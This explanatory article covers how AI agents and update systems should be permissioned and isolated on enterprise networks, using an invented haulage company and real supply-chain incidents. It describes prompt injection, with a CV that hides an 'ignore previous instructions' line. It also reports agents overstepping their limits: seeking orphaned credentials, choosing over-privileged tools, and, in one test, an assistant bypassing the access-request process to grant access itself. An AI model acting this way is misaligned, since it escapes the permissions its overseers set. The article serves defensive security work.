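# How AI agents and automated tools should be permissioned and isolated on shared enterprise networks

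## Shared networks and the software that acts on them

An enterprise network connects an organisation's laptops, servers, databases and cloud services, and gives people and programs a common way to sign in to them. Much of the work on the network happens without a person involved in each step. Automated tools, which are conventional programs such as updaters and device managers, install patches and change settings on thousands of machines at a time. In recent years companies have added AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools with limited human direction.

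AI agents and automated tools need access to be useful. Permissioning means deciding what each program may do. Isolation means confining a program to limit how far any harm it does can spread. Both matter more on a shared network, where programs depend on the same accounts, connections and update systems, so one compromised update or stolen password can damage many machines at once.

### An invented company

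Marlow Freight, an invented haulage company, has 4,400 laptops and desktops and 600 servers. Four shared services and two AI agents act on these 5,000 machines. Each service and agent has a blast radius, the set of systems and data it could harm if it failed or an intruder took it over.

| Component | Work | Blast radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity provider | Checks who is signing in, and vouches for people and programs to other services | Every account, and through the accounts all 5,000 machines |
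| Update server | Stores approved patches and delivers them on a schedule | All 5,000 machines |
| Device manager | Changes settings, installs software, locks or wipes machines remotely | All 5,000 machines |
| Package proxy | Fetches and stores software packages from the internet for machines that cannot reach it themselves | The 600 servers, which get their packages only from the proxy |
| Ticket agent | Reads staff requests for help, looks up records, and answers or calls in a technician | The records of all 5,000 machines, if it may read the whole database |
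| Patching agent | Reads security notices, decides which machines need which patch, and instructs the update server | All 5,000 machines, by way of the update server |

The shared services at the top of the table are ordinary products, and a company of this size could hardly run without them. They are also shared points of failure, because a fault in one affects every system that depends on it. The patching agent controls no machines directly and stores no patches, but it can affect every machine the update server can because it can send the update server commands.

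### One request, from ticket to database

Dana, who works in accounts, writes to the help desk that her laptop has been slow and asks whether it is due for replacement. The ticket agent is a program wrapped around a language model. The program sends the model Dana's message and a list of tools. The model returns the name of one tool, a lookup in the device-records database, along with her laptop's number. The program runs the lookup, passes the result back to the model, and repeats this process until the model produces an answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing similarly, as a model that works for a user by calling tools in a loop.

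Before the lookup can run, the agent's program has to authenticate, or prove what it is. It does so with a credential, which is a secret or key, such as a password or an API key (a fixed string), that proves a right to access something. The ticket agent uses a private key to sign in to the identity provider, which issues a token. A token is a credential for a limited purpose and time, which a service checks before acting on a request. This one names the agent and Dana, the person it is acting for, permits only reading device records, and expires after ten minutes. Such tokens commonly follow a standard called OAuth. Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that OAuth is already the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

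The token's short life is worth the trouble. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a static API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. An ordinary token has the same weakness, but someone who stole one at Marlow would have at most ten minutes to use it.

Once the agent is identified, authorisation determines what it may do. Rose, Borchert and colleagues set out a widely used model of authorisation in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), also from NIST. A gateway, which they call a policy enforcement point, intercepts the agent's request to the database. A policy engine then grants or refuses access based on the company's rules and facts such as whether the agent's server has its latest patches. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening the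 connection or keeping it shut. Marlow's rule follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each user, program or agent only the access its work requires. The ticket agent may read the device record of the person who wrote the ticket, but it may not edit that record or read the finance director's.

The request also has to cross the network. Marlow has segmented its network, dividing it into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. The agent's server is in one zone and the database in another, and the firewall between them lets that server connect to the gateway and little else. The agent's program runs inside a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. An egress allowlist specifies which destinations outside the company a workload may contact and blocks all others. The ticket agent's list has one entry,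 the firm that hosts the language model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026 by the chipmaker's in-house team of attackers, treats control of outbound traffic as mandatory because unrestricted outbound access lets an intruder send data out or control the machine remotely.

The database returns one row. Dana's laptop is four years old, the model drafts a reply, and she gets a new one.

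She would have received the same reply if Marlow had given the agent the database administrator's permanent password and an open network. The reply would probably have come sooner, and the agent would have been easier to build. NIST's identity staff observe that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, which partly explains why companies use them. The difference appears only when something goes wrong, because the damage can then reach the whole database instead of one row.

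### How an agent differs from a script

Before Marlow adopted a patching agent, it patched its machines with a script. At 2 a.m. every Wednesday, the script went through a list of machines, installed the approved patch on each, restarted the machine and logged any failure. If a disk was full, the installation failed and a technician found the log entry later that morning. An engineer could read the whole script and list every permission it needed.

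The patching agent instead gets a goal, such as closing a newly announced flaw on every server by Friday, and chooses its own steps. When it meets the full disk, it may delete old logs to make room. If its account has no right to delete them, it may try a different tool or use a password that somebody left in a configuration file. NIST's identity staff warn that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, and that even under strict limits they may exploit a vulnerability or pick up orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody manages them. This can happen without an attacker. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents, during training or testing, act without instruction in ways that undermine the rules set for them.

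Even an agent that stays within the rules may take more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents each picked a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked. The paper attributes this to the model getting no signal about privilege while it is planning. Access controls apply later, when the agent tries to carry out the plan.

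OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a paper for security managers, begins by comparing employees with conventional software, both of which companies already know how to manage. Employees can use judgement and ask for help when a task falls outside their role, while conventional software works much faster. An agent works at the speed of software, but nobody has written its steps down in advance, so an engineer can't read them to decide which permissions it needs, as they could with a script. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking a web-browsing agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The right permissions are to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent has already read text that strangers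 may have written. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent can be attacked through the text it reads. In prompt injection, someone plants text in that material, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

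The title refers to an older attack in which a criminal types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data in separate channels. A language model takes in everything through one channel, as a run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that mechanism distinguishes orders from other content. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. Training models to prefer their operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out a further complication, which is that agents are supposed to pick up some instructions as they work. A tool's manual is outside text, for example, and an agent that took no direction from it could not use the tool.

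A hijacked agent does damage through the rights it already holds. This makes it a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. The term comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, whose 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler the right to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had the right to write there.

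Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which one it was using. The problem arose even though no line of code was faulty. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer what he called capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

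Like the compiler, Marlow's ticket agent has its own rights and takes requests from everybody. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing a job the attacker had no right to do. David C goes further and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Unlike a compiler, a model cannot be repaired, so one can only reduce the chance of confusion and the harm that follows. He is attracted to the simple rule that a model reading a party's text should, while doing so, have no more privileges than that party.

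### Zero trust

Company networks traditionally relied on a guarded perimeter. Anyone who got past it, including an intruder, could use a broad range of systems. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Under zero trust, the company checks each request and does not trust any of them because of their location on the network. A request from a desk at head office has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel, and permission to use one system does not extend to others. The decision depends on who is asking, the state of the device, and circumstances such as the time of day. The check may have taken place "sometime recently" rather than at the moment of the transaction. In the airport comparison, the aim is to move the checkpoint as near to each aircraft as possible and make the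 boarding area tiny. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter-based security. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which includes example implementations.

Checking every request does little to stop a valid request made for a bad purpose. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with an employee's credentials and computer may still be able to reach whatever that employee can. Similarly, a ticket agent following a planted instruction signs in with its own key, from its own server, and requests a record it has permission to read.

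### Where the limit should sit

Almost everyone who writes about agents wants to limit them, but they disagree about where to enforce the limits. On a phone, permissions fairly clearly belong at the boundary between apps and the operating system, because apps have to ask the system for access to the camera or contacts list. Christodorescu and colleagues find no such natural boundary in most agents. Rules about clicks and keystrokes break as soon as a page changes, and there may be no underlying mechanism to enforce rules about intentions.

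Specialists in identity management would start with the agent's account, giving each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that the company can withdraw. NIST published ten similar principles on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

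Others think permissions set by account are too coarse and would grant new ones for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role only because nobody could reset a person's access for every piece of work. An agent's task is machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task arrives. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* similarly contrasts access rules that a company reviews every quarter with a system that has to run in real time, and Google Cloud wants an agent's powers to adjust to its purpose.

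Professional security testers who attack agents tend to put more trust in controls outside the agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company's testers routinely bypassed defences that relied on instructions to the model. It recommends sandboxes, blocks on outbound traffic and other controls that the model cannot change.

The most cautious position is that of six national cyber agencies, which advise organisations in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under this advice, Marlow could probably keep its ticket agent, with a narrow view of the database, but would have to think hard about whether to use an agent that can change all 5,000 machines.

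## How one compromised update or shared service damages many systems

Relying on a single update server usually helps Marlow, because a technician can fix a security flaw on all 5,000 machines by approving one file. But an attacker who can put a bad file on that server, or on the systems of a software maker that supplies it, can reach the machines through the same update process instead of breaking into each one.

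### From one file to thousands of servers

cPGuard is a security program for Linux servers that host websites. Its maker, OPSSHIELD, keeps new versions in online storage, and a small program on each customer's server checks for updates at intervals and installs them. On 2 November 2026 an attacker with a key to that storage uploaded several fake versions within five minutes. As Zorz reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026), about 2,950 servers installed the fake update over the next 70 minutes or so.

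The servers all trusted the same source, so one upload reached every server that checked for updates in time. They then ran the file as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. Security software normally runs as root because it has to inspect every file and delete the malicious ones, and updaters often need similar power to replace parts of the system.

With that power, the fake update collected scrambled copies of passwords, database passwords, keys to cloud storage, and the keys that administrators use to log in to other servers. It also took the history of commands typed as root, which may include passwords and tokens. The last step is to use these credentials elsewhere. A stolen login key opens every server set up to accept it. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) lists among the stolen data the files in which a server records the other machines it has connected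 to, so a thief could get both a key and a list of places to try it.

Removing the fake update does not undo the last two steps, since a copied password keeps working until someone changes it. OPSSHIELD therefore told customers to change passwords and replace login keys as well as install the corrected version. It confirmed that the attacker had retrieved some of the data.

The script sent what it collected to OPSSHIELD's licensing server, where the attacker later retrieved it. An egress allowlist would probably not have stopped this, because a company running cPGuard would have had reason to allow that server.

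How long the exposure lasted is less clear. According to the advisory, the attack was detected within 12 hours of the launch, but the sample log shows one server installing five fake versions over ten hours. That is hard to reconcile with a 70-minute window, so some servers may have been exposed for much longer. Zorz reports that the attacker went from first probing the company's systems to releasing the fake update in about ten hours. OPSSHIELD takes this speed as a sign of attackers using AI tools, although it had not yet worked out how this attacker obtained the storage key.

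The gateways and toolkits that companies use to run AI agents arrive through similar channels, and attackers have compromised some of them too.

### What a signature proves

Software makers commonly sign their updates to protect them from tampering. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Each customer's machine computes the hash again, uses the matching public key to check it against the signature, and refuses the file if they don't match.

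Signing software works well against someone who alters a file after the maker has signed it. It can also stop a thief who has only the access key to the download storage, provided the maker keeps the signing key elsewhere and customers' machines check the signature. But a valid signature only proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. If an intruder changes the software before the maker signs it, the signature covers the intruder's changes too.

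Intruders compromised an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors large networks. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They got into the build system, which turns Orion's source code into a finished program, and left software there that waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. An engineer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compromised update and began distributing it in March 2020. Customers' machines checked the signature, which was valid, and installed the backdoor.

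Up to 18,000 customers received the update. In February 2021 the White House reported that the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of the recipients. The backdoor lay idle for up to two weeks, then sent the attackers the name of the network it was on, which let them choose which networks to exploit. In some of those networks they stole the key that the sign-in service used to sign tokens, so they could forge a token for any account.

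The number of machines that install a bad update can be a poor measure of the harm it does. The backdoor did little harm to most SolarWinds customers, but a few lost control of their sign-in systems. The attackers' restraint helped them stay hidden until December, about nine months after the first tainted update.

The backdoor needed to contact its operators over the internet. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told a senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking outbound connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised it, and that the agency had seen this work on some networks. An egress allowlist would have been far more effective here than in the cPGuard case, because the stolen data had to go to an address the customer had no reason to trust.

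SolarWinds has since started building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in every environment to avoid notice. The comparison would not catch a malicious change in the source code, since every environment would build from the same altered code.

### Spread inside a flat network

The SolarWinds attackers moved through a small number of networks manually, while NotPetya spread automatically. NotPetya was a destructive program that the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military. On 27 June 2017, the attackers distributed it through the update system of M.E.Doc, Ukrainian tax-filing software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying.

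NotPetya spread between machines in two main ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March. It also took passwords from the memory of each machine it infected and used them to log in to others with ordinary administrative tools. The second method worked on fully patched machines, so one unpatched computer could bring down a network that was otherwise up to date, especially if an administrator had recently logged in to that computer.

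The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the victims. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that its Ukrainian business had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's network was too flat, with few internal barriers to stop a program in one office from reaching the others. Greenberg also reports that Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold the company's accounts and decide who may sign in. These servers copied their data to one another, and Maersk relied on those copies as its backup. NotPetya wiped every controller except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut.

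If Marlow's network were flat, a bad update to one accounting laptop could damage all 5,000 machines. With segmentation, the damage might be limited to the laptop's zone, unless the updated program found a password that worked elsewhere and a permitted connection where it could use it.

### A fault without an attacker

A company can also lose thousands of machines at once because a supplier made a mistake. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which on Windows runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there stops the whole machine, while errors in ordinary programs usually stop only the program itself.

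At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to help its Falcon security software recognise a type of attack. A rule in the file referred to a twenty-first value, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many belonged to hospitals, banks and other large organisations. Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights, or 4.6% of the day's schedule. Technicians had to start many of the crashed machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, because withdrawing it did not repair them. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies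 had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

Checking the file's signature would not have stopped the faulty update, since the file really did come from CrowdStrike. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not the smaller files that defined what it should detect. Even companies that tested every new version on a few machines first got the faulty file on all their machines at once.

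CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and letting customers decide when to install them. It also added checks for the kind of mismatch that caused the crash. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems, and it has added a feature that lets Windows fetch a repair when a machine can't start. It is also working with those companies to move their software out of the kernel. These changes should make another mass crash less likely, but they would be less effective against a file like the SolarWinds backdoor, which caused no visible trouble on the machines that installed it.

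### Code that browsers fetch on every visit

Companies can't delay updates to some shared services. Optimizely, for example, helps companies test different versions of a web page. A company adds a line to its site that makes each visitor's browser fetch a script from Optimizely and run it. If the script changes, the next visitor gets the new version.

On 16 November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in Optimizely's signup process to add code to existing customers' scripts. Scott Helme, the founder of Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring such scripts, traced the attack as it happened. His *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (2026) lists 178 affected organisations, including the BBC, Zoom and HSBC. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's, copied payment card numbers and tried to break into iPhones running old software. Visitors didn't have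 to click on anything. Krebs on Security's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026) quotes the researcher Zach Edwards, who says customers place the script near the top of the page so that it runs as soon as the page loads.

The attack affected only some of Optimizely's customers. Helme's team found the code in 188 of the 1,611 scripts it examined, and Libnanews' *Optimizely* reports that the company put the share affected at under 5%. Cimpanu's *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (2026) says the attack lasted about 16 hours, but Report URI's times for the first infected script and the last cleanup are nearly 19 hours apart.

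Helme's *Reflecting on the Optimizely Incident and Why We Keep Failing* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the way companies treat code on their own servers, where a second developer usually reviews each change and automated tests run before release. The same companies let visitors' browsers run outside code that none of their staff have seen. A page can list the hash of the script it expects, and the browser will then refuse anything else. This check suits scripts that stay the same, but Optimizely's script changes whenever a customer edits an experiment, so a fixed hash would make the browser reject every legitimate change too.

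A site can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists where scripts may come from and where the page may send data. Report URI compared the policies of 159 affected organisations with what the malicious code needed. Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* gives the results:

| Browser policy | Organisations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
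| No policy | 68 | 43% |
| Policy that let the code run and send data out | 50 | 31% |
| Policy that let the code run but stopped it sending data out | 17 | 11% |
| Policy that blocked the code | 24 | 15% |

The 50 organisations in the second row had a policy that didn't protect them. Listing Optimizely's address as a trusted source didn't help, because the attacker's addition arrived inside Optimizely's own file. In most cases the addition was a single instruction to fetch a larger program from a new address. A policy that named only the sources the site needed would block that download. However, many policies include a setting that lets any trusted script load further scripts, and Optimizely's help page recommends it. The attacker also made a version that carried the whole program inside the script, to run if the browser blocked the download. This version relied on another setting, which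 some Optimizely features need and which appears in Optimizely's full sample policy.

Report URI has a commercial interest in these findings, and it compared written policies rather than observing what happened to visitors. The policies are public, though, and the mechanism is simple. About a quarter of the organisations, 41 in total, had rules that would have stopped the script from sending card numbers to the attacker. At 17 of them, the script could still have swapped a cryptocurrency address on the page, because visitors would then have sent the money to the attacker themselves.

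The known takings were only about $7,040 by that evening. Helme thinks the victims were lucky, because someone who could run any code on the BBC's site could have published a false report of a nuclear strike.

### A stolen administrator account

An attacker who controls a device-management service can do great damage without malicious code. Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, used Microsoft's Intune to manage its computers and phones. On 11 March 2026 attackers used Intune to erase thousands of them. Researchers at the security firm Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a group linked to Iran, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

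The erase command has legitimate uses, such as protecting the data on a lost phone. TechTarget's *News brief* cites researchers at the security company Halcyon, who said an attacker would need the rights of an Intune administrator or a global administrator, who controls a company's whole Microsoft environment, to issue it. Stryker said it had found no malware or ransomware. Software that scans for malicious files would have had little to detect, and the devices had no basis for rejecting a genuine command from the system that managed them.

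Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data, but Stryker has not confirmed those numbers. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and the company was still restoring systems more than a week later. TechRadar's *US medtech giant Stryker suffers outage after apparent Iranian cyberattack* quotes Stryker's statement that it believed the attack had stayed within its internal Microsoft environment and that its products were safe to use.

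A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged American organisations to harden their device-management systems. AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) summarises the advice, which includes least privilege, phishing-resistant sign-in, and approval by more than one administrator for high-impact actions. The last measure is the most relevant to the Stryker attack, because an attacker with one stolen account could not carry out a mass erasure without a second administrator's approval.

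A daily limit on erasures would help too. Marlow's technicians might erase a few lost or retired laptops in a normal day. If the device manager refused more than 20 erasures a day, an intruder would need 250 days to erase all 5,000 machines, and somebody would notice long before that. The limit would have to apply to every administrator, and raising it would have to require a second person's approval, because otherwise the intruder could turn it off.

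### The arithmetic of staged release

In a staged release, the company sends an update to a small group of machines first and to the rest only after checks. How much damage this prevents depends mainly on how soon somebody notices that the update is bad.

Suppose N machines take an update at an even rate over T hours, and the company withdraws it after d hours. If d is shorter than T, the number of machines hit is about

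N × d/T.

If Marlow's 5,000 machines update evenly over 24 hours and the vendor withdraws a bad update after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, about 270 machines (5,000 × 1.3/24) will have installed it. If the updates are spread evenly over two hours instead, about 3,250 will have.

Now suppose that a first group, making up a share r of the machines, gets the update and the rest wait. As long as the company withdraws a bad update before the wait ends, at most rN machines are hit. With a first group of 2%, that is 100 machines. If the company notices too late, the rest begin to update as well. With a wait of h hours, and the other machines then updating evenly over T hours, the total is about

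rN + (1 − r)N × (d − h)/T.

The table gives the results for four ways of releasing an update at Marlow.

| Release plan | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | After 12 hours | After 30 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All machines at once | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Evenly over 2 hours | 3,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Evenly over 24 hours | 270 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| First 100 machines, a 24-hour wait, then the rest evenly over 24 hours | At most 100 | At most 100 | 1,325 |

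Releasing an update slowly, without a first group, gives reasonable protection against a fault that people notice within an hour or two. When detection takes half a day, holding the update at a first group protects much better. Neither would have helped with SolarWinds, where nobody noticed the compromise for months. Staging works only if the bad update does something visible, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid.

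The first group also has to resemble the rest. If a fault appears only on machines with a certain old printer driver, and 1% of Marlow's machines have it, a random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance rises to 95% if 3% of machines have the driver. Many companies test on the IT department's laptops, which tend to be newer and more alike than everyone else's. A better group would include some machines from each department and each type of server.

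Another problem is that the formulas count only the machines that install the update. NotPetya needed just one computer at Maersk to start spreading, and the passwords stolen by the fake cPGuard update may open servers that never ran cPGuard. The figure of 100 is therefore an upper limit only for a fault that doesn't spread, such as a crash. To contain an attacker, Marlow would also need to segment its network and keep powerful credentials off the machines in the first group.

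### The cost of waiting

The main objection to staged release is that updates often fix security flaws, so delaying them leaves machines open to attack. NotPetya used a flaw that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier. Releasing a patch can even increase the danger to unpatched machines, because attackers may compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Customers can have very little time to install a security patch. In April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a widely used control panel for web hosting, announced a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes* records that the patched version came out about four and a half hours later, and that a working attack was public 27 hours after the announcement. That left customers about 22 hours to install the patch before anybody could copy the attack.

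If Marlow had needed a patch on that timetable, the slowest plan in the table would have patched only the first 100 machines by the time the attack became public. The other 4,900 would have stayed unpatched for about 14 more hours on average, and the last of them for nearly 26.

The usual answer is to give urgent fixes a separate, faster path. Marlow might send an urgent patch to the first 100 machines, wait two hours, and then update the rest over the next six hours. Every machine would have the patch within eight hours, with 14 hours to spare in the cPanel case. A fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's would still hit at most 100 machines. But this path protects less well against less obvious faults. A bad update that took 12 hours to notice would reach all 5,000 machines.

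Marlow can reduce that risk by using the fast path only for machines that attackers can reach. A flaw in software that faces the internet may be urgent for 40 servers and much less so for 4,400 laptops. Marlow can patch the servers within hours and the laptops on the normal schedule. If the patch is faulty, the company loses at most 40 machines before the slower checks have time to catch the fault.

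Urgent updates still need to go to a small group of machines first, even if only briefly. CrowdStrike released configuration files quickly because new attacks can spread within hours, and in 2024 it sent a faulty one to all customers without this step. The crashes began almost immediately, so even half an hour on a small group would probably have exposed the fault.

An attacker who controls a software maker's release system can also label a malicious file as an emergency fix, and a company that trusts the label will rush to install it. Marlow could require confirmation from a second source, such as CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, before anyone, including its patching agent, may choose the faster schedule.

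## The view that agents should be managed as identities of their own

Much of the damage at Maersk, Stryker and cPGuard's customers occurred because passwords and keys were in the wrong hands. Companies had this problem long before they had AI agents, and identity specialists have spent decades developing remedies.

In their August 2026 post, NIST's identity staff argue that agents are bringing back the old failures because companies rushing to show results are returning to practices that security teams had been trying to eliminate. They propose giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it.

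Vendors largely agree. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises replies to a related NIST request. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others favoured agent identities with verifiable credentials, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise thinks existing security frameworks need to be extended for agents rather than replaced. Some of these companies sell identity products and would gain if customers took the advice, but the mechanisms they recommend are mostly public standards, so anyone can check how they work.

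### Four old habits

People often share their own passwords with agents. Suppose Omar, a technician at Marlow, lets the ticket agent use his login. The database then records the agent's lookups under Omar's name, and if the agent misbehaves, Marlow can't shut it out without locking Omar out too.

The next habit on NIST's list is using long-lived keys. Developers leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where other people and agents can find them. Many agents exist only briefly, and their credentials often outlast them. For example, an agent might run for four minutes and leave behind a key that works for a year.

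Broad access tends to build up gradually. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes a team that gives an agent a wide "Reader" role because the agent only needs to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody adds more write access than the fix requires and never reviews it. Permissions can also add up across systems. An agent that can use email, files, tickets and a code repository may look harmless in each one, although nobody has approved what it could do with all four.

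The fourth habit is to run an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account. Developers like the convenience, but the agent can then open whatever the employee can, and other systems can't tell the two apart. NIST expects local agents to remain in use and suggests confining them in a sandbox. Local agents also make a central register of agents hard to keep, though registers have gaps even without them. PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* points out that a developer can create or delete an agent inside a business application without involving the company's identity system.

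NIST also warns against asking people to approve too many requests, since they start to click "allow" without reading.

NIST's staff don't say how many agent failures come from these habits. The best argument for their view may be a small incident described in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. A company was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and went straight to the control that grants access. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

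With a shared administrator account, that attempt would probably have succeeded, and the log would have shown only that an administrator had granted access. The same attempt from an account that can only file requests produces an error message, so the protection works even when the model's judgement is poor.

### How a program gets its token

An agent that fetches its password from a vault needs another credential to open the vault. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this problem by identifying a program from the outside. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE, software that implements it, as one way to identify agents. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, SPIFFE gives running programs identities, which SPIRE issues and replaces automatically.

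At Marlow, a SPIRE helper runs on every server. The helper has already authenticated its machine to a central SPIRE server, for example by using a security chip. When the ticket agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without a password. The helper gets three details from the operating system: which account is running the program, which file it started from and the file's hash. If these match what Marlow's administrators registered for the ticket agent, the agent receives a private key and a signed certificate with its name on it. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE renews it while the agent is running.

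The agent's configuration file contains no secret that someone could copy. If someone alters the program, its hash changes and it won't get a certificate.

The agent now has to use its identity to get permission to act. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the process in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The agent sends the identity provider two tokens, one representing Dana, which it received when she signed in to the help-desk form, and one representing itself. It also names the service and the access it is requesting. The provider checks both tokens and Marlow's rules, then issues a new token.

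It helps to request access to one service at a time, because under the standard, a request for three permissions at four services covers all twelve combinations, including ones the agent never needed. The new token should also have a short lifetime, because it has no lasting link to the old ones. If Marlow closes Dana's account a minute after the token is issued, the agent's token will normally keep working until it expires.

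An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a way to change that:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and sends the public one with its request for a token, along with a signature that proves it holds the private one.
2. The identity provider binds the token to the public key, for example by writing the key's fingerprint into the token.
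3. Each time the agent uses the token, it signs a fresh proof with the private key. The proof covers the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The database's gateway checks the signature, the key's fingerprint and the other details, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof. Also stealing a proof gains the thief little, because each proof works for only one type of request to one address, expires quickly, and has a number that the gateway can refuse to accept twice.

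DPoP doesn't help if the attacker is running code inside the program that holds the key. Fett and colleagues describe this problem in browser applications, where malicious code can use the key from within the application, or sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere. A gateway can block the future-dated proofs by requiring each one to include an unpredictable number that the gateway has just issued, but this doesn't stop malicious code from using the key within the application. The same would be true of an agent's program.

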